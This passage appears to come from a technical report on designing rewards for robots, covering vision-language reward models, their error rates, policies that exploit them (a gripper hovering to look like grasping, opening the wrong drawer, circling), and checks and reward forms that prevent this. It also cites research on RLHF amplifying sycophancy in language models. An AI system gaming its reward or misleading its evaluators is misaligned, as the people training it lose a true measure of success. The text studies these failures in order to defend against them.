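The full formula also contains two tiny corrections. The constant 0.9 adjusts the model's confidence, which Chen set with separate validation data.

Chen trained it on 52,598 attempts. Other models labelled 10,216 of these, which were videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online. Chen kept a video only if OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on its label with high confidence, and discarded it if Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had also labelled it and disagreed. This filter does not remove mistakes that all three models share.

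The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of successes and the percentage of failures that a model labels correctly. The general-purpose GPT-6 Astra received only four frames, so its comparison with RoboJev is not equal.

| Model | Familiar type of arm, 268 attempts | Unfamiliar laboratories, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
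| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Robometer | 67.7% | 59.8% |

Robot training helped on the familiar arm but not in new laboratories. Robometer's low figures depend on the fixed cut-off of 0.5. In the new laboratories, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time, so a different cut-off would probably have improved its figures.

When successes are rare, most positive rewards can be false, as in the earlier example of random false positives. If a robot succeeds on 2% of its attempts and the model mislabels 4.8% of both successes and failures, 71% of its positive rewards are false. At the 21.8% error rate from the unfamiliar laboratories, 93% are false. The share may be lower in practice, because Chen found that RoboJev's probabilities were often too low in those laboratories. A designer can also require a higher probability before giving a reward, but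 this causes more false negatives.

RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per attempt and costs about $0.19 in computing per 1,000 attempts. Chen has not yet used it as the reward for training a policy.

### What the camera has to show

A model can judge success from video only if the video shows whatever determines success. One person labelled 200 of the shared videos for Chen and, in 65 of them, could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Liang and colleagues point out that a camera does not show contact forces or how firm a grip is until something visibly slips. A camera pointed at a plain floor also does not show whether a mobile robot is moving.

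The model also needs enough frames. Ten evenly spaced frames from a 20-second attempt are 2.2 seconds apart, so an event that lasts half a second has less than a one-in-four chance of appearing in one. When RoboJev received only final frames, the chance that it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure fell from 89% to 78% in the unfamiliar laboratories. Robometer uses eight frames for the whole attempt so far, and Liang and colleagues warn that it may miss important past events in long or partly observed tasks. Visiting three rooms and returning is one such task, since the last frame may look exactly like the first.

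The third requirement is a viewpoint like those in the training videos. The larger RoboReward model's average error was 0.67 points overall but 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. However, SOLE-R1 taught robots some tasks from camera positions absent from its training data. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini gave the best rewards when they saw only the view from an external camera. Wrist cameras often showed little except the gripper, and when the researchers combined both views in one image, the models sometimes reported seeing several robots.

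This is a disadvantage for a lost mobile robot, whose onboard camera moves with it and usually does not show the robot. A fixed camera in the room would help, but it could also measure the robot's position directly. A vision-language model would then mainly save the work of calibrating the camera and writing the reward.

Better cameras cannot fix every error. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

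| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not see the object's state clearly | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Mistook a promising position for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

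The first two causes come mainly from the camera view, and more frames or another camera could reduce them. They account for 63% of SOLE-R1's failures and 25% of GPT-5's. The next two come from the model misinterpreting the evidence it had. They account for 24% of SOLE-R1's failures and 60% of GPT-5's. The division is approximate because a better model might also detect a faint sign of contact.

Rewording the instruction is a cleaner test because the images stay the same, so any difference in score can come only from the model. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines reward models that score the same attempt differently when the instruction is paraphrased. Chen lists this sensitivity to wording as a known weakness of vision-language rewards and did not test RoboJev for it.

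### Robots that walk or drive

Few examples exist of learned rewards for robots that cannot reliably sense their own position. Some learned rewards exist for legged robots, but most of these address how the robot moves, not where it is. *Video2Reward* (2024) generates reward functions from videos of a gait. With these rewards, four-legged robots learned to amble and run, and their feet followed the paths in the video more closely than with rewards written by people or a language model. As with the A1's imitation reward, a close match does not show that the robot moves forward.

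*MAPL* (2026) comes closer to the problem, because its robots had to walk at a commanded velocity. The method trained a reward model on 500 comparisons between pairs of attempts, made by the language model GPT-5 mini. The resulting policies eventually performed as well as policies trained with carefully tuned rewards on every terrain, and better on some. A designer who wants to use this method on a robot without a speed sensor would first have to check whether the comparisons or the reward model rely on the true velocity.

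*Sensing, Social, and Motion Intelligence in Embodied Navigation* (2025) describes the usual navigation reward as a weighted sum of terms for success, progress, safety and effort. Early systems that drove to given coordinates relied on privileged position and compass data. Newer ones estimate the robot's position from its camera, so the policy can run without those data, but the estimate does not by itself provide a correct progress reward for training.

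*Progress-Think* (2025) uses learned progress in navigation. Its model describes in words the part of a route instruction that the robot has completed, such as "leave the kitchen and turn left". The training reward is the sum of three terms, which reward choosing the correct action, writing it in a valid format and keeping the progress description no longer than the full instruction. The length term discourages exaggerated progress, but it does not check whether the robot has left the kitchen. The action term requires the correct action at each step, which a lost robot practising on its own does not know.

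## How policies exploit learned rewards

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on a reward learned from human comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

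### When two outcomes look the same

A single camera view gives little information about depth. A gripper closed around an object and a gripper hovering in front of it can look almost identical, so even careful evaluators may give both the same score.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 50% of its attempts to grasp an object and 95% of its attempts to hover where it appears to be grasping it, and evaluators approve 90% of the images of either success. Trying to grasp then earns 0.45 on average, and trying to hover earns 0.86. If the evaluators become suspicious and approve only 20%, hovering still earns more, 0.19 compared with 0.10. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

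Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of this failure. When each run s always produces the same observations o, the learning system infers the return

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

G is the true return, and B is the probability that the evaluator assigns to each run s′ after seeing o. Two runs with the same observations therefore get the same inferred return. The formula resembles the belief-based reward discussed earlier, but the evaluator who holds this belief does not know the policy. An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how often the policy hovered would give correct feedback on average.

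Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is optimal for G_obs but not for the true return with one that is optimal for the true return but not for G_obs. They prove that the first policy has at least one of two faults relative to the second. It may lead the evaluator to overestimate its return more, as the hovering gripper did. Or it may sacrifice true return so that the evaluator underestimates its return less, like an arm that wastes time holding every object up to the camera.

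Telling the learning system what the evaluator could see sometimes helps. In four small simulated tests, this produced the best policy three times, whereas the ordinary method never did. But several reward functions can still fit the feedback, and some of them reward bad behaviour.

### Rising reward without success

A reward model can also be wrong even when the images contain enough information. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with rewards only from a vision-language model that judged whether the arm had succeeded. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the arm never completed the task. The model often signaled success too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut.

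Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the reward model before the robot starts practising:

1. Cut each successful demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames. Human labels show whether the task is complete at the end of each clip.
2. Give a second vision-language model the current instruction and examples of the mistakes it causes, and ask for a better one.
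3. Test the new instruction on the clips and keep it if its score is higher.

The program repeats the last two steps 100 times. The score is

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority, which fits the earlier finding that false positives do more harm than false negatives. But an instruction that rejects every clip scores 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.01. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search several times and kept the best result.

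Demo2Reward used three demonstrations for a task in which an arm moves a can. The new instruction cut the share of unfinished clips accepted from 26.1% to zero, but also cut the share of finished clips accepted from 100% to 68.8%. In one set of simulated tasks, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40%. On a physical arm that put a lid on a pot, it performed about as well as a hand-written success test. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

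Some of the new instructions, such as one that called a blue stick red, worked better despite describing the scene incorrectly. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the lighting or camera view changes. The unfinished clips also come only from successful demonstrations, so none shows the arm completing the action on the wrong object. An instruction with a perfect score could therefore still reward that mistake.

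### Success and wrong-object failures rising together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this mistake in two simulated tasks. In the drawer task, an arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. In a *wrong-object failure*, the arm did not open the middle drawer that far and instead pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. In the stacking task, the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a wrong-object failure meant stacking a decoy cube instead. The decoy was either blue or nearly the same red.

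The arm started with a policy trained on demonstrations. In each training run it made 5,040 attempts, with a reward from either Robometer or the larger RoboReward model. Control runs used the simulator's measure of task completion, which for the drawer was the distance opened divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

The initial drawer policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the average percentage-point change after training.

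| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability at the end | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, published training method | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five runs in the first row. The small rise in wrong-object failures with the true reward could be due to chance. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement under every reward.

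Robometer's published method subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the run when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, this test classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of real successes. It also did so earlier for the wrong-object failures, after 236 of 300 steps on average, compared with 295 for real successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore ended the run sooner and reduced the total penalty.

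The effect also appeared on a physical arm that used the simulation-trained policies without further training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Each figure comes from 120 trials. The 14.2-point difference between the two trained groups has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clearer than its size. The increase in success with Robometer, from 10.8% to 17.5%, could be due to chance.

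### Why the accuracy test missed the problem

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, this fell to 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The overall figure hid the problem because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer:

0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

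The last number is for all other failures, most of which made little progress. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues then kept the images and changed the instruction. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer, originally the wrong-object failures, averaged 0.60. With the instruction "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell to about 0.01. Robometer could therefore distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it did not reliably take into account which drawer the robot was supposed to open.

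### Which outcomes training makes more common

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that two rewards can disagree, but not which behaviour training will favour. A more specific prediction is possible if the training objective includes a penalty for departing from the initial policy. Let τ be a complete attempt, r(τ) its learned reward, π₀(τ) its probability under the initial policy and π(τ) its probability under the new one. Training maximises

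Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The *KL divergence*, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)), measures how far the new policy π has moved from π₀. It is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β makes the penalty stronger.

To find the best policy, define

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) over all attempts. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ) / π₀(τ)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(τ) in the objective, π₀ cancels out and leaves

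β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the new policy, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Under π*, each attempt's probability is its initial probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior belief, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the same formula for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole sequences of states.

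Grouping attempts by outcome gives

new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) for that outcome) / Z

If β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

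The initial drawer policy gives a worked example. Its 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt with the same outcome gets that outcome's average score. With β = 0.5, the calculation is:

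- successes: 0.172 × exp(0.64/0.5) = 0.618
- wrong-object failures: 0.141 × exp(0.61/0.5) = 0.476
- other failures: 0.688 × exp(0.18/0.5) = 0.985

Dividing each number by their sum, 2.08, gives new shares of 29.7%, 22.9% and 47.4%. Successes and wrong-object failures become more common because both score well above the average.

The next table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties. It also shows what would happen if successes scored 0.61 and wrong-object failures 0.64. Each cell gives the percentages of successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.

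| Penalty | Successes score slightly higher | Wrong-object failures score slightly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.2 / 14.1 / 68.8 | 17.2 / 14.1 / 68.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 29.7 / 22.9 / 47.4 | 28.1 / 24.4 / 47.5 |
| β = 0.1 | 60.7 / 36.8 / 2.4 | 46.3 / 51.2 / 2.5 |
| β = 0.01 | 96.1 / 3.9 / 0.0 | 5.7 / 94.3 / 0.0 |

The order of the two high-scoring outcomes hardly matters while other failures are common, but once those failures have almost disappeared, a difference of 0.03 between the two scores decides the result. In the last column, success rises from 17% to 46%, then falls to 6%.

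Luo and colleagues found both patterns. Five training runs from another initial drawer policy changed 302 test attempts from other types of failure to successes and 189 to wrong-object failures. Another experiment limited training to selecting among 24 fixed noise patterns, which the policy turned into movements. Over two runs with one learning algorithm, successes fell from 22 to 8 of 128 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107.

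The formula is only approximate when training can change the whole policy, because the robot can also learn new behaviour. Using the 512 individual scores, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

### What an outcome displaces

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so its score had to be compared with the average over all attempts. In the stacking task, the initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so decoy stacks mainly replaced target stacks. An increase in decoy stacks therefore depended on their scoring higher than target stacks.

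Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. Luo and colleagues used this preference to make a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

| Arrangement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | more common | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | no increase | 18% → 0% |
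| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | no increase | 18% → 0% |

In the third arrangement, the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, and their combined scores favoured the target's position.

In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. Comparing those two averages would have wrongly predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. Training instead replaced them with target stacks, because target stacks averaged 0.73.

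### Checking a reward before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that uses only the initial policy:

1. Run the initial policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could displace.

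The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, far fewer than the 5,040 in one training run. Its predictions were right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The check can also use real video. On the physical arm's initial attempts, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 while all attempts averaged 0.10, so the check would have rejected Robometer. A person would have to label such videos, but only once.

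The check covers only failures that the designer thought to label and that the initial policy already produces. If the initial policy never hovers in front of an object, the recorded attempts cannot show how the reward model would score hovering. The designer must also know which outcomes compete, and identifying them took extra analysis in the stacking task. Comparing averages is exact only for small changes to the policy. After longer training, a few attempts with extremely high scores can matter more than the average.

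### Putting the other objects back

When a reward fails the check, a stronger penalty only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, a program restored the recorded scene for each of the eight frames. It left the arm and the object named in the instruction in place, moved every other object back to its starting position, and rendered the image again. If the instruction did not name the upper drawer, opening it earned no credit because it appeared in its original position.

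With these images, wrong-object failures averaged 0.19 in the drawer task, below the overall average of 0.27. Training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where training had increased decoy stacks, it now reduced them from 20% to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained with this reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

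Two simpler fixes failed. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" gave wrong-object failures higher scores than most successes. Giving no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the arm nearly always nudged another drawer even when it succeeded.

Re-rendering only works on scenes that a program can restore and render, so it can't be applied directly to video from a physical robot. The designer must also know which objects should stay still. Most simulators that can restore a scene can also measure whether the robot completed the task, and in the drawer experiment, using that measurement as the reward worked just as well. Re-rendering is therefore most useful when the simulator has all the object positions but a reliable test of success is hard to write.

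### Low error does not ensure good behaviour

Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a related result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025). Luo and colleagues summarise it as showing that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this gap to the change in behaviour that training causes.

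In the earlier example, a reward model mistakes a white radiator for the charging station. Suppose one run in 1,000 of the initial policy ends at the radiator, and the model scores those runs 0.9 too high and all others correctly. Its average error is then only 0.0009. Suppose also that all the other runs fail and score 0. With β = 0.5, the best policy under the penalty ends at the radiator in 0.6% of runs. With β = 0.1, it ends there in 89% of runs, and the average error rises to 0.80.

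Experiments with language models support testing a reward model on the behaviour of the policy it will train. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on other text but low accuracy on the policy's own outputs trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even found a negative correlation between a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and how much it improved the policy. These experiments do not show how large the effect is for robots.

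### Two corridors that look alike

None of these studies tested a robot that was unsure of its position, so applying their results to one is an inference. A robot in a building with two identical corridors could make a mistake much like opening the wrong drawer. Suppose it has to stop at the end of the north corridor, and the reward model receives only images from the robot's onboard camera. The initial policy reaches the north end in 10% of runs, the south end in 30% and neither in 60%. The model gives a reward of 0.8 at either end and 0.1 elsewhere.

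With β = 0.5, the formula predicts that the robot will reach the north end in 18% of runs and the south end in 55%. The success rate and the error rate both nearly double. Weakening the penalty further eliminates the runs that reach neither end, but the robot still reaches the south end three times as often as the north end. If the reward were discounted and the south corridor were closer, training would favour the wrong corridor even more.

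The usual accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because the model would still score a random success above a random failure 83% of the time, counting ties as half, even though it cannot distinguish the two ends. Luo and colleagues' check would detect it if a person with a floor plan recorded where each run ended, because the south end's average of 0.8 is far above the overall average of 0.38.

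Their repair would not help, because the robot is in the wrong place and no object has moved. Rewriting the instruction would not help either if the images are identical. The closest equivalent to OpenAI's white lines would be a coloured sign in one corridor, with an instruction that mentions it. The sign would have to appear in the frames that the reward model receives, so a sign at the corridor's entrance would not help if it receives only the last frame.

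## Combining reward terms and testing them

A designer can predict many exploits before training, by describing the behaviour and calculating its reward by hand. The following procedure starts with that calculation:

1. Write down the true reward, as if the robot's position and speed were known.
2. List what the robot can sense during training and how each sensor errs, then write a computed reward from those readings.
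3. List ways to score without succeeding. For a mobile robot, these include standing still, pushing against an obstacle, circling, shuttling, blocking a sensor and ending the run early.
4. Script each behaviour, or steer the robot through it by remote control, and calculate its return. Change the reward if any of them scores as much as the intended behaviour.
5. Train briefly.
6. On a sample of runs, compare the computed reward with a measurement that plays no part in it, such as a person counting laps.

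Luo and colleagues' check for learned rewards resembles step 4, with recorded attempts in place of scripted ones.

Published rewards often fail step 4. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses rewards from research on self-driving cars to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards for which the calculation was possible gave the crash a higher return.

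They also calculated how much risk each reward tolerates. If a share p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying parked earn the same when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a patrol robot earns 4 for completing a lap, but if it crashes halfway it earns only 2 and loses 10. Driving then earns more on average than standing still if the robot completes just over two laps in three. To make driving the better choice only when fewer than one lap in 1,000 ends in a crash, the designer must raise the penalty to about 4,000. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States are estimated to achieve. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually so that a robot still learning to drive keeps moving. A designer can do the same with effort penalties.

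All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove well. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and training length used to tune it, so an exploit can appear when someone trains for longer.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a setting as complex as traffic. A corridor is simpler, but step 3 still covers only behaviour the designer thinks of. Lists of past cases can help. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected solutions found by learning systems.

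### Four behaviours in a corridor

Suppose a robot has to patrol a 40 m loop of corridors at a commanded 0.3 m/s. It has wheel encoders and a camera but no means of locating itself. The true reward is its speed of progress round the loop. The table shows how four behaviours score under three computed rewards, all in metres per second.

| Behaviour | True reward | Commanded speed | Encoder speed | Lower of encoder and camera speed |
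|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives round the loop | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pushes a wall with stalled wheels | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Spins its wheels on a slick patch | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drives in tight circles | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The encoders show that the wheels have stalled, and the camera shows that the robot on the slick patch is not moving. Neither reveals the problem with the circling robot, because it is actually moving at 0.3 m/s.

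Circling is a realistic risk. The camera-guided hobby robot in *Problem and Setup* drove at a fixed speed and lost reward only for collisions. It first learned to drive in tight circles, so its builder added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight. On the corridor loop, a robot could mostly avoid such a penalty by driving up and down a single corridor.

Taking the lower of two speed estimates tends to underestimate the robot's speed. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the lower one is 0.028 m/s too low on average. If camera tracking fails over a plain floor and the speed estimate drops to zero, the robot earns no reward for driving there.

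Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a single score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. If a person ranks driving first and the three failures tied for last, encoder speed scores 0.33 and the lower of the two speeds scores 0.58. Commanded speed has no score because it ties every pair.

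In one study, 11 practitioners were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that trained good policies when they saw this coefficient. But a score of 0.58 does not show that circling ties with driving for first place. The highest-scoring failure is more useful than the overall agreement for predicting exploits.

### Passing landmarks in order

The reward needs some sign of progress round the loop to distinguish patrolling from circling. Suppose the designer puts a printed marker with its own code at each of the four corners, 10 m apart, and the robot earns 1 point for each new marker it detects. At 0.3 m/s, it passes one every 33 seconds and earns 1.8 points a minute.

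The new reward must also go through steps 3 and 4. If any marker counts as long as it differs from the last one, the robot can earn points by turning on the spot at corner 1, where its camera sees markers 4, 1 and 2. At one full turn every 10 seconds, it earns 18 points a minute, ten times as much as patrolling. Accepting markers only in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 limits this exploit to three points, because marker 3 is out of sight. The fixed order also stops the robot from earning points by shuttling between two markers.

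Other exploits remain:

- The robot can detect a marker from far down the corridor and turn back early. Counting a marker only when it looks large in the image prevents this.
- It can cut through an office that connects two corridors. An extra marker halfway along each corridor closes this shortcut.
- A glass door can reflect a marker. Rejecting any marker that appears less than 25 seconds after the last one limits the gain.

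Strict order increases the reward lost to missed detections. If the camera misses 5% of markers and the program waits until the next lap for each missed one, patrolling earns about 83% of the full reward, which is still far more than the failures earn.

The markers work partly because they are a crude positioning system that identifies four places. If the designer uses doors or posters instead, the exploits can return when two of them look alike.

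Landmark rewards also arrive late. At ten steps a second, the markers are 333 steps apart. A reward that far away counts for 3.5% of its value with γ = 0.99 and 72% with γ = 0.999. Adding the speed reward would give more frequent feedback. But with γ = 0.999, a speed reward of 0.3 per step totals 300, while the marker rewards total only about 2.5, so circling would earn 99% as much as patrolling.

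### Multiplying, capping and ending runs

Adding two reward terms lets the robot earn either one without the other, while multiplying them makes each a condition for the other. Isaac Lab's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot simulator, demonstrates this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that has to drive in a commanded direction. The first term, *speed*, is the robot's forward velocity, which is negative in reverse. The second, *alignment*, is the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the commanded direction, which ranges from −1 to 1.

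When the reward was the sum of speed and alignment, the robots only inched forward. When it was the product, they learned faster but reversed towards any target behind them, because negative speed times negative alignment gives a positive reward. The tutorial's last version, speed × exp(alignment), made them turn round and drive forward.

The table gives the average reward for five behaviours at 0.3 m/s. The last column shows another option, which the tutorial does not test.

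| Behaviour | Speed + alignment | Speed × alignment | Speed × exp(alignment) | max(speed, 0) × alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives forward as commanded | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Reverses in the commanded direction | −1.30 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Stands still, facing the right way | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives forward in circles | 0.30 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Drives forward the wrong way | −0.70 | −0.30 | 0.11 | −0.30 |

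Standing still earns 77% of the full reward under the sum, which may explain the inching. The exponential version still rewards driving the wrong way, so circling earns 47% as much as driving correctly. The version in the last column avoids both problems by ignoring negative speeds but keeping the sign of the alignment. All these versions use the exact speed and heading from the simulator, but a lost robot would have to estimate both.

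A drawback of multiplying reward terms is that, early in training, a robot that meets only one of the conditions earns no reward, so it gets no signal that its behavior is partly right.

A *gate* is a product in which one factor is 0 or 1. In the corridor, the program could give the speed reward only during the 40 seconds after each new marker. A patrolling robot never loses any reward, because it takes only 33 seconds to reach the next marker. With γ = 0.999, circling forever earns 99, compared with 300 for patrolling. With γ = 0.99, circling still earns 98% as much as patrolling, because rewards after the first 40 seconds add almost nothing to the discounted return.

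Ending the run after 40 seconds without a marker would reduce the return from endless circling as much as the gate does, but the gate lets a lost robot find the next marker and start earning rewards again. Ending a run discourages a behaviour only if the robot would have earned positive rewards by continuing.

A *cap* limits how much reward a term can give. Like a target-speed band, it removes the incentive to keep spinning the wheels faster, but a robot that spins them at 0.3 m/s on the slick patch still gets as much reward as one that drives.

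A lower limit on the reward can remove useful information. Because the HoneyBadger's reward could not fall below zero, any tilt above 18 degrees earned zero at every speed, so the reward gave a badly tilted robot no information about which way was up.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of models or estimates whose disagreement serves as a warning. A common formula is

reward = average − k × standard deviation

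where k sets the degree of caution. On the slick patch, the encoder estimate is 0.3 and the camera estimate is 0. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.15, so with k = 1 the reward is zero. With two estimates and k = 1, this formula always gives the lower one. The circling robot keeps its full reward because the estimates agree, so more estimates of speed would not help.

A designer could also measure the runs on which the speed estimates disagree most. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, similarly use disagreement to choose which pairs of outcomes a person or language model should compare. The sample should also include random runs, since errors that the estimates share cause no disagreement.

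### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, but it can fail. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments did not penalise riding away from the goal, so the agent circled the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 m and collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

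Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simpler version. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds 3. One step forward and one step back then earn a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two steps forever earns more than an agent that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward. Their solution uses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

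F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, the discounted shaping rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, every potential except the first cancels in the sum of the shaping rewards. The total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank. If the bicycle's potential rises as it approaches the goal, it loses the shaping reward it gained by approaching when it rides away.

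*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that the formula is also necessary, because any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some problems.

The choice of potential still affects how fast a robot learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at the potential. A bad potential therefore acts like bad initial estimates, which the robot needs extra practice to correct. Even an accurate reward model may provide a poor potential. The model in *Event2Reward* picked the successful attempt from a pair 95% of the time, averaged over ten tasks, but according to the paper, this does not make its progress estimates useful for shaping.

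### Shaping with an estimated position

The patrol robot cannot compute a potential from its true position, but the cancellation works for any number the program can record. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials computed from the history of visited states. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) shows that it also holds for potentials computed from a belief. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee still holds if the potential is wrong or changes during training.

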